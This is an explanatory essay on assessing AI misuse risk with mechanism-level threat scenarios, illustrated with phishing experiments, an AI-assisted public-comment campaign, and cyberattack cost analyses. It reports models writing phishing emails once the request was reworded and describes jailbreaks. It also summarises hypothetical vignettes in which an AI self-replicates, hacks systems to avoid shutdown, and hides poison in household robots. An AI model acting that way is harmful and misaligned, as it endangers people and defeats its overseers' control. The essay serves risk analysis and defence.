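# Assessing AI Misuse Risk with Specific Threat Scenarios

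## What risk, misuse and threat scenario mean

Spear phishing is email fraud aimed at a specific person. The attacker looks up the victim's job, colleagues and interests and writes a message that fits them. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, estimated that a human attacker needs hours or days of research for each victim, which makes the work worthwhile only for valuable targets. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the research and write the email for a few cents.

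One way to assess the risk of AI misuse is to write out a case like this in full, stating who would do the harm and to whom, by what steps, what limits them now, and which of those limits AI removes. The result is a threat scenario. Each step is a claim that evidence can support or refute. Carlini's "hours or days" is one such claim, and it looks too high. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves doing the job by hand for four people and needed about 34 minutes per person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, allowed a security researcher only seven minutes per recipient, and 24.2 per cent of the recipients still clicked.

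The premise still holds in a weaker form. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations, $34.55 an hour, 34 minutes of work costs a little under $20, compared with roughly four cents for their automated tool. That difference still changes which targets are profitable to attack, but an assessment based on "days" of work would have overstated it many times over.

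### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

People use the word "risk" for a danger, for a probability and for a bad outcome. A more exact definition comes from two consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer to the first is a scenario, *s*; to the second, a probability, *p*; to the third, a measure of damage, *x*. An analyst who lists every scenario they can think of, each with its *p* and *x*, has a set of triplets, and Kaplan and Garrick say that this set is the risk:

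$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

This makes the scenario part of the definition of risk, because a probability has to be the probability of some event. The question "how risky is AI-written phishing?" can't be answered until someone says which events count, such as a stolen password, a diverted salary payment, or a hospital that cannot open its records.

To illustrate the definition, suppose a university lists three effects that phishing might have on it in a year, at most one of which will happen.

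| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker reads one mailbox | 0.20 | $5,000 | 0.26 |
| An attacker diverts a payment to a supplier | 0.05 | $100,000 | 0.06 |
| An attacker locks the network and demands a ransom | 0.01 | $5,000,000 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom, and plotting it against the size of the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Many engineers reduce all this to one number. A common definition of risk, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives alongside the 1981 definition, is probability multiplied by consequence. Adding up that product for all the scenarios gives the expected harm, which here is $1,000 + $5,000 + $50,000 = $56,000. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster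 with a frequent nuisance. Almost nine-tenths of the $56,000 comes from an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening. A university that was certain to lose $56,000 every year would face a quite different problem but have the same expected harm.

Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, given what the analyst knows, and "frequency" to mean a count over repeated trials. This lets an analyst assign probabilities to events that have no track record, as is usual with AI misuse. To allow for doubt about the frequency itself, their fuller definition replaces the single number *p* with a probability distribution over how often the scenario would occur. An analyst can then say, for instance, that they are 90 per cent confident the frequency is below some value.

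One objection is that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear power plants, worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the objection and added an "other" category to the list, whose probability the analyst estimates from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. They also replied that every alternative to building reactors has unimagined scenarios of its own, so incompleteness alone cannot settle whether to build them. The second reply applies reasonably well to AI, but the first applies poorly because it relies on years of operating experience with similar plants, and AI developers replace their leading models within months.

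The definition is still in use. Paté-Cornell (2025) cites it in describing quantitative risk analysis as computing the probability and consequences of failure scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI.

### The parts of a scenario

A *hazard* is a source of danger, and a *harm* is the damage that results. Touzet and colleagues describe scenario building as laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm. Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean to explain how hazard differs from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* because the liner has better safeguards. Safeguards can reduce a risk but never eliminate it.

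In the phishing case, the hazard is a model that can research people and write to them convincingly. The harm is the stolen money or copied records. The safeguards are spam filters, staff training and login systems that require a second proof of identity, and a scenario has to account for how well each one works. When Czybik and colleagues tested their messages against a university's commercial filters, the filters flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. A second login step might still stop an attacker who had obtained a password, so the failure of one safeguard does not necessarily lead to harm.

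The *threat actor* is the person, group, company or state that would carry out the misuse. Czybik and colleagues' threat actor is an outsider who collects staff addresses from public web pages, sends email from lookalike domains, and runs freely available models on private machines so that no AI company can observe the work. Other actors would behave differently. A thief wants many small successes at low cost, whereas the attackers who phished John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, wanted one man's emails and could spend time on him.

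The *target* is whoever or whatever the actor attacks, in this study the 7,741 employees of a German university. Even that description was too coarse, because a web search on the email address found public information for only 4,010 of them, and automated personalisation was not possible for the rest.

The *baseline* is the level of harm to expect if the actor had only the tools available without the AI system in question. *Uplift* is how much the AI system raises the actor's chance of success, volume of attempts or range of targets above that baseline. Czybik and colleagues ran a field experiment that shows how far the answer depends on the comparison:

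| Type of email | Emails sent | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person or a model | 4,331 | 3.9% |
| Personalised by a language model | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 24.2% |

The model more than doubles the click rate for an attacker who would otherwise send everyone the same message. Part of that gain probably reflects who received which email, because most of the generic messages went to staff about whom there was no public information. Among staff about whom there was some, click rates for generic messages were between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent, in groups of about a hundred people, so the gain among comparable staff is closer to a doubling than a tripling.

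An attacker who would otherwise write each email by hand gets worse emails from the model but can send many more of them. The researcher who wrote by hand spent nearly twelve hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. The automated system produced an email every 45 seconds, at about three cents each, and got 330 clicks. The uplift here comes from the number of attempts, so comparing one machine-written email with one human-written email would not have shown it.

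### Why a capability is not a risk

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues point out that most published attempts to estimate AI risk go little further than such tests, and object that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A capability score describes the hazard. To estimate the risk, an analyst must also identify an actor with a reason to use the capability, a target within the actor's reach, the safeguards between them and the loss that would result.

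Phishing experiments show how much those other parts matter. Fully automated emails drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues and from 10 per cent in the one by Czybik and colleagues. The models differed, but so did the circumstances. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent the fully automated messages to about a quarter of them. Czybik and colleagues wrote to thousands of employees of a university that had just warned them about phishing. Each click rate therefore reflects the circumstances as well as the model. Both experiments used models now well behind the best available, so their click rates may understate what an attacker could achieve today.

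Easily obtained personal details do not guarantee a convincing email either. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 working Americans rate AI-written phishing emails that used four levels of information about them, from their employer's name up to a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 per cent, but raised the average rating for convincingness by only 2.4 points out of 100. Details that matched a participant's real work helped, while wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. The participants knew that the emails were simulated, so their judgements are weak evidence of how people behave in a busy inbox.

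None of these researchers measured what happens after the click. Heiding and colleagues needed the share of clicks that end in a payment to the attacker, found no credible figure, and borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing, ranging from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent. With the same model capability, fully automated phishing leaves the attacker $11.20 an hour worse off than an average American job would at the lowest rate, and $309.60 an hour better off at the highest.

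The same capability can also strengthen a safeguard. Heiding and colleagues gave 363 phishing emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written their automated messages, and it detected 97.25 per cent of them. It raised no false alarms, although the test included only 18 legitimate emails.

Evaluations provide stronger evidence when a model fails them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, would typically use them to argue that a model lacks the abilities a given misuse requires. If a model cannot find out anything about a victim, it cannot complete the first step of the spear-phishing scenario, and the later steps need no study. A model that passes this test may still fail at a later step, so those steps remain to be studied.

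### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is deliberate human use of an AI system in a way that harms others, whether or not it is legal. The definition depends on the user's intention because the output often doesn't show it. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the request said only "email". They observe that a good phishing email and a legitimate one differ only in the sender's intention.

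Shah and colleagues use intent to distinguish misuse from accidents and misalignment. In an accident, which they call a mistake, the system causes harm although nothing in its internal workings indicated that harm would follow. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly, in a broad sense of the word, pursues aims that its developers did not intend. All three could produce an email that looks fraudulent. A criminal who has a model write to a payroll clerk in the director's name is misusing it. An office assistant program that copies the wrong bank details into a genuine invoice has had an accident. An agent asked to raise survey responses is misaligned if it impersonates the dean against its developers' intentions while having information that this is deceptive.

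The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can guard against misuse by restricting who gets access to a dangerous capability and watching for suspicious requests. Ordinary testing prevents many accidents. Misalignment has to be addressed in how the system is trained and supervised, since there may be no ill-intentioned person to keep out. Shah and colleagues add structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems and that no single one of them could have prevented by acting differently. They also warn that these categories overlap, since a misaligned system might, for example, recruit a malicious person to help copy it to somewhere its developer can't control it.

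Their definition of misuse is narrower in that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. This excludes a government that trains its own model to track dissidents, and a company that harms its customers with a product that works as the seller designed it. The wider definition covers both, but it leads to disagreement about what counts as harm in cases the law doesn't address.

### Origins of the method

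Threat modelling comes from computer security and means working out who might attack a system, by which steps, and where a defender could stop them. One of its tools is the attack tree, which has the attacker's goal at the top, such as diverting a salary payment, and branches down into the different ways of reaching it and the steps each requires. The event tree comes from safety engineering. It starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and forks at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. The Reactor Safety Study combined event trees with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. Scenarios of this kind reached AI through work such as a 2018 report on its malicious use, and analysts now use quantitative risk models to assign numbers to the steps. Unlike the accidents studied in safety engineering, misuse involves an attacker who looks for the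 weakest safeguard.

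## What makes a scenario specific enough to assess

An attacker who finds one route blocked can try another, so an analyst has to describe each route in enough detail to see where it could fail. A scenario is *mechanism-level* when it specifies the actor, the actor's motive, the target, the steps in order, the bottleneck (the step, skill or cost that currently limits the harm most), what AI contributes to each step, and the defences the actor is likely to meet. It also has to be specific enough that a finding about one step could change the assessment, which a long description does not guarantee.

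The actor's motive determines when they will give up. A thief stops when the work costs more than it brings in, while a government pursuing a dissident may keep going. The order of the steps matters because a defence that stops an early step makes the later ones irrelevant. The bottleneck matters because it is where AI could make a difference, since making an easy step easier changes little.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split each scenario into steps small enough for a specialist to estimate. To check their estimates, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This was a very small test, with one expert and three planted errors, but it was possible only because the estimates were specific enough to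 be wrong.

Harm categories and capability claims are easy to mistake for scenarios. A harm category such as "disinformation" groups outcomes by type but contains no claim that could turn out false. A capability claim such as "a model can write a different letter for every resident of a city" leaves out who would want the letters and what would happen after they arrived.

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so its steps are at least possible. But investigators often can't establish what AI contributed or what would have happened without it. Murray and colleagues rely on incident reports to estimate the baseline. However, they consider reports about AI too scarce for robust statistical analysis and think they may not be a guide to newer models.

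A fictional vignette has actors and an order of events, but its author chooses details that make the story coherent, and a reader can't easily tell which details the ending depends on. One example is *AI 2027*, a long story about AI development in which AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, calls it coherent but quite unlikely.

### Rewriting "AI will undermine democracy"

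It is hard to think of evidence that would count against the claim that AI will undermine democracy. "AI will give governments a false picture of what the public wants" is better, because it identifies a harm. "Lobbyists will use AI to send regulators fake letters from the public" adds an actor, a target and a method, but there is still no bottleneck and no account of how a letter affects a decision. A mechanism-level version might begin with a consultant working for companies that would lose money under a proposed rule on gas appliances. The consultant wants a regional air-quality board to reject the rule, and the plan has five steps:

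1. The consultant obtains the names and email addresses of thousands of residents.
2. A language model writes a differently worded letter for each of them.
3. The consultant sends the letters in the residents' names without their consent.
4. The board's staff accept the letters as real public opposition.
5. Enough board members change their votes to defeat the rule.

The bottleneck today is persuading thousands of people to write, or composing thousands of letters that don't look copied. AI removes the second obstacle. The likely defences are staff who contact the supposed senders and board members who give little weight to the number of letters.

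Something close to this may have happened in Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while its agenda items usually attract a handful. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, which sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

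| Step | How to check it | Evidence from California |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining names | Ask where the addresses came from | CiviClick's chief executive said it contacted over half a million people from its own database |
| AI writes the letters | Compare the texts and obtain the platform's records | CiviClick advertises AI help with letters, but how the campaign used AI is unclear |
| No consent | Contact the supposed senders | Five people replied to the agency: two had sent a comment and three knew nothing about theirs |
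| Staff accept the letters | Read the agency's internal records | Staff became suspicious and contacted a small sample, but got too few replies to reach a conclusion |
| Votes change | Interview board members | Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the vote |

Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 letters were unauthorised. The evidence is also too weak to support the headline's claim that the letters swayed the vote. Two members voting the other way would have reversed the result, but the members were under other pressures too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

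Further findings could change the assessment. If most of the residents had agreed to the letters, the campaign was closer to ordinary lobbying. If copied form letters would have worked just as well, AI added little, even if the impersonation was real. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate. Establishing whether the residents consented would be enough to show whether this was misuse, though no finding about this campaign would settle whether AI will undermine democracy.

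### The argument from cheap labour

The bottleneck in the letter-writing scenario is human work. Carlini gives a general argument about harms of this kind, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost and reluctance of human workers limit some harms at present.
2. AI models can do the same work cheaply and without refusing.
3. Those harms can therefore grow even if models never become better than skilled people.

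The first premise is well supported on cost. Even at the fastest manual rate in the phishing experiments, an email costs about $4 in average American wages, compared with about three cents for a model. Carlini applies the same reasoning to surveillance, which once required a team for each suspect.

There is less evidence about people's reluctance to help criminals. Carlini argues that most people wouldn't cheat the elderly out of their savings, and that every accomplice a criminal recruits might go to the police. Both claims are plausible, but organised fraud exists, so reluctance evidently makes staff harder, but not impossible, to find. The premise also applies only to harms limited by a shortage of labour. One way to check is to ask what the actor would do with a hundred free and willing assistants. A phishing gang would send far more personalised email, but someone trying to make a biological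 weapon might still lack the laboratory skill.

The second premise, about cost, is also fairly secure. Carlini estimated in March 2025 that models had become a hundred times cheaper over three years. Lower costs also make new crimes worthwhile. Criminals who break into a computer have usually encrypted its files and demanded a ransom. Few gangs would pay a person to read an ordinary victim's documents, but a language model can search every file for evidence of an affair or a false claim on a CV, then write a blackmail letter based on what it finds. Carlini reports that recent malware has begun to do this, which requires only the ability to read and summarise.

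"Without refusing" is too strong. The phishing experiments showed that many models refuse some requests, at least until the user rewords them, although Carlini writes that a ruthless model "will never refuse to do the work". Elsewhere in the essay, Carlini answers this objection by pointing to weaknesses of this kind. Attackers can use jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Even a model immune to jailbreaks usually can't tell who is asking or why, so a person who wants to find a flaw in a program in order to exploit it can claim to be repairing it. A model that refused everything a criminal might find useful would also have to refuse a great deal of ordinary work.

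A model's refusal is also a weaker obstacle than a person's. An employee who refuses may warn the victim, whereas an attacker whose request fails can reword it or switch to a freely available model on a private machine. Refusal is a greater obstacle when the attacker needs a leading model that only its developer can run, or when the request reveals its purpose. Carlini notes that Anthropic and OpenAI screen most or all of their traffic for attempts to get help with biological weapons. A more defensible version of the premise is that, for many kinds of work, an attacker can easily find a model and a wording that will avoid a refusal, though this has to be checked for each scenario.

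Extra labour from a model greatly increases harm only if the actor doesn't soon reach another bottleneck. Suppose a gang sends 100 fraudulent emails a day, one in fifty succeeds, and the gang can move the money from at most three victims a day before banks notice. It robs two people a day. If a model lets it send 10,000 emails, 200 people fall for them, but the gang can still rob only three, so a hundredfold increase in labour raises the harm by half. Without such a tight limit, the harm could grow almost in proportion to the labour, even with a model of ordinary competence.

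### Four stories of catastrophe

Scenarios are harder to test when they depend on AI systems that do not exist yet. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote four vignettes about a hypothetical future system with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion and protein design, and human-level planning. He thought such a system about as likely as not to exist by 2035. Each vignette ends in catastrophe or the serious threat of it:

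- A user leaves a model collecting facts about physics for several weeks. Gathering information becomes its overriding aim, and it breaks into other computers to run thousands of copies of itself, then attacks power grids and communications to avoid being shut down.
- Companies compete by making their business AI more ruthless. One system plans to eliminate all competitors and hides a way of producing poison in household robots, which sell in the hundreds of millions.
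- A government launches a cyberattack with an AI system that copies itself. Some copies lose the restriction on whom to attack, and humanity permanently loses the use of its digital devices.
- Terrorists steal a protein-design model, recruit several biologists and spend two years making a virus deadlier than natural ones.

Only the virus story is misuse from beginning to end, although the cyberattack starts as misuse. Steinhardt thought all four scenarios were too specific to be likely. But after working through the details, he concluded that hacking and bioweapons were harder than he had expected, and he moderately lowered his probability of a catastrophic outcome.

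In the first story, for example, Steinhardt calculated that the system would need about 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second for a few thousand copies to think at human speed. Engineers told him that spreading the work over hijacked home computers would be about a thousand times less efficient than using specialised hardware. That raised the requirement to 10<sup>21</sup>, about a tenth of his estimate of all the computing power in the world at the time. The largest hijacked network he thought plausible could supply about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup>, less than a tenth of the requirement. He concluded that smaller data centres were a more plausible target, since part of a single one could supply the original 10<sup>18</sup>.

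Two biology experts consulted about the virus story leaned towards thinking its exact path infeasible, partly because the virus's designers could not test and improve it on human subjects. They also thought that other, more feasible paths could lead to a virus that killed between 1 and 10 per cent of the world's population, so refuting this story would rule out only part of the risk.

These were informal conversations with a few specialists, so Steinhardt's revised view is one person's judgement. The computing calculation is still a good example of a mechanism-level finding. He identified a step, estimated what it required, found that one version fell short, and adjusted his view.

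### How detail misleads

Details make a scenario testable, but they can also make it seem more likely than it is. The probability that two things both happen can never exceed the probability that one of them does:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \leq P(A)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of *B* given that *A* happens. If each of the five steps in the letter-writing scenario had an 80 per cent chance of success after the previous one succeeded, the whole plan would have a 33 per cent chance. People who judge such a plan by how coherent it is are likely to guess higher.

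The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

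One objection is that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate the probability of each statement on a scale, which gave them less reason to read it that way, and 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When a further group was offered a bet on one or the other, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, the less probable option. The size of the fallacy does depend on the wording. Other critics have pointed out that "probable" has several everyday meanings, which may account for part of the effect, although the bet did not use the word.

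Their experiments on forecasting are closer to threat scenarios. In 1982 they asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also occur. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events. A separate sample of 245 students gave an average probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood killing more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 per cent to a flood that deadly caused by an earthquake in California.

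No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. If so, the others' estimate was too low, and the scenario partly corrected a failure of imagination. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to judge probability.

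They also found a partial remedy. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. That share fell to 25 per cent when they asked instead how many men out of 100 were in each group, and to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55. An analyst can similarly ask how many of 100 consultants who try the letter-writing plan would get past each step.

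### When one scenario can stand for many

A defender of detailed scenarios can reply that each one stands for a class of paths to the same harm, not a prediction of one exact story, and that the class is more probable than any single path. For example, if a fraud could succeed by ten independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 26 per cent. An analyst who considered only one route would badly underestimate the danger.

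The reply works when the analyst says what belongs to the class and assigns the probability to the class as a whole. It is most useful when the paths share a step. If all ten frauds end with moving money out of a bank, and the bank stops 95 per cent of such transfers whatever came before, each fraud has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding with a single transfer. A finding about that step applies to every path. Steinhardt's calculation about home computers applied to fewer cases, because a system could use a data centre instead.

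A scenario needs a limit on what counts as "something like this". Steinhardt gave each vignette a probability of between 3 and 20 per cent that something like it was *possible*, assuming that the hypothetical system existed. For it to happen, a system would also have to make the attempt and succeed. He said he would want to judge feasibility for the general category of risk rather than the exact sequence of events. But if an analyst can replace every refuted path with another that nobody has described, no finding can lower the estimate, and the scenario is no more specific than a harm category.

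Too much detail can also make an estimate too low. Murray and colleagues point out that splitting a broad step, such as "the attacker gets into the network", into particular techniques leaves out any the analyst hasn't thought of. An expert judging the broad step might have allowed for those. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how it is done, and drop any step the attacker could do without. Combining their lists of cyberattackers, targets and types of attack produces 560 possible scenarios, which they narrow by past incidents, plausibility and the kinds of help AI might give, while keeping some novel ones. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models nine scenarios.

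## How to tell what AI adds to a threat

The *marginal risk* of an AI system is the expected harm that it adds to the baseline:

$$\text{marginal risk} = E(\text{harm with the AI system}) - E(\text{harm without it})$$

An actor without the system would use something else, perhaps a search engine, existing software, hired help or an older model. Suppose a fraudster wants a fake online shop that collects card numbers, and a new model gives them a 30 per cent chance of getting one that works. All the figures here are invented.

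| What the fraudster would otherwise use | Chance of a working fake shop | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and tutorials | 5% | 25 percentage points |
| Last year's model | 27% | 3 percentage points |
| A hired web developer | 40% | −10 percentage points |

One analyst could truthfully report that the model makes the fraudster six times as likely to succeed, while another, who compares using the model with hiring a developer, could truthfully report that it makes the fraudster worse off. The second comparison applies only to a fraudster who can afford a developer and trusts them not to go to the police.

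The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A company about to release a model needs to know what the release would add to what people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the company compared how well its new model, Beam, and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The results were not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Even a firm finding of no difference would have meant only that Beam added little to Kimi K3. Both might still have been far more useful than a search engine.

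Comparing each model with the previous one also hides gradual change. If six models in a row each raise an actor's chance of success by 20 per cent, every developer can report a small marginal risk even though the chance has roughly tripled. A government that wants to know how far AI has changed a threat therefore needs a fixed baseline from before these models existed.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and models. It also warns that a comparison at release isn't enough for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can retrain it and weaken its protections.

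### Kapoor and colleagues' six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. They wrote it for open-weight models, but it needs little change for other AI systems:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
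3. Establish what already defends against it.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever it adds.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In the first, an attacker uses a model to find flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools and could run them on their own code first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk low.

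The second case was sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, so some risk already existed, as in the first case. But users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared an adapted model, people with no editing skill could use it. There was already evidence of real victims. Many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so nobody could withdraw them, and defenders were left trying to limit the spread of the adapted models and the images. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable.

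The judgement about software flaws rested on assumptions stated under step 6, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not much change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved greatly since February 2024, so that judgement needs redoing, starting with those assumptions.

When they applied the procedure to seven published analyses of misuse, they found six incomplete, though they added that this did not make the analyses wrong. A shortage of studies means only that nobody has shown a marginal risk, not that the risk is small. They also acknowledge that the procedure offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for threats that nobody has thought of.

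### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Step 4 calls for evidence, and some kinds are much easier to get than others. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) sort them by three questions about a system X and a malicious use Y.

| Stage | Question | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can X do Y at all? | Experts who try to misuse the system | Whether X is better than the alternatives |
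| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Benchmarks, experiments, estimates of its value to the actor | Whether anyone will use it this way |
| Observed use | Do people use X for Y? | Monitoring by AI companies, journalism, incident databases | How much goes unseen, and what would have happened without X |

Plausibility tests are fairly quick, and a developer can run them before release. A single success shows that the system can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret because testers may not have found the way to get the system to perform, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. They cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a prompt improved a model's results. Extra software or permission to retry might improve them further. A developer who uses a failed test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to show that the testers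 tried hard. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin that counts a model as plausibly capable if it comes close enough to succeeding.

The performance stage covers quality, reliability and cost, as well as how AI compares with other methods. For example, the field experiment on phishing at a German university compared machine-written emails with generic and handwritten ones.

Observed use is the only one of the three that directly shows what malicious people want to do. But they try to hide it, and those who get caught may be less careful than the rest. A company can monitor only its own services, so even if it reports no cases, people may be misusing open-weight models on their own computers.

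### Finding the bottleneck

A model can perform well at most of an attack and still add little to the threat. Suppose an attack has four required steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.01, each given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole attack works is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.00648$$

or about 1 in 154. An AI system that makes the first three steps certain raises this to 0.01, which is about 1.5 times as high. Another system does nothing for those three steps but raises the last one to 0.1, and multiplies the overall chance by 10. The system that performs three steps out of four perfectly would make the better demonstration, and it matters far less.

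This arithmetic assumes one attempt at each step. If AI let the actor make 100 independent attempts at the last step, the chance of at least one success there would be 63 per cent and the whole attack would work about 41 per cent of the time, even though each attempt would be no more likely to succeed than before. So an analyst should also ask whether failure at the bottleneck ends the attack or the attacker can try again.

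In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for the bottlenecks in real cyberattacks. They divided an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious program or message), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and the attacker's objective, such as copying out data. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, and on detailed reconstructions of past attacks that the security firm Mandiant had made. From these they chose seven types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion helps to find where AI matters, but it makes the selection unrepresentative of cyberattacks in general.

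To find out which stages were hard, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the theft of customer data from the credit agency Equifax. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and reconnaissance in seven. On average, weaponization took 36 per cent of the resources and reconnaissance took 19 per cent.

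They treat the cost of an attack as the main thing AI changes. Finding an unknown flaw in a program can take an expert months, so only well-funded groups have been able to carry out some attacks. They propose tracking the change in cost the way economists track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks and updating it as attackers' methods change. They would score each model by how much it lowers the cost of each stage of an attack.

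These shares limit how much AI can lower the cost of an attack by helping at one stage. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64 per cent as much as before. If reconnaissance were also free, it would cost 45 per cent as much. The total would collapse only if AI cut costs in most of the stages.

An expensive stage also differs from the 0.01 step in the arithmetic, because an attacker with enough money can pay for an expensive stage, but money may not help with one that nearly always fails. The experts estimated costs for someone with their own skills, and an amateur might find installation impossible even though the experts thought it cheap. A single case can also change an average greatly. The average cost of the final stage is $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

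Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, 50 hacking challenges that tested bottleneck skills. It solved 11. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection but only 6.25 per cent of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. This difference matters to a defender but is not visible in the total. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. However, these success rates are for the model working alone, and estimating how much it would save an attacker also requires judging how people would use it.

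### Trials with and without AI

A randomised uplift trial directly measures how AI affects people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use AI. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a large enough difference in results is evidence of what AI added. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify how a study was designed, what quantity it estimated or whether the effect was good or bad. In these trials, "uplift" means a change in human performance, which is only one factor in risk.

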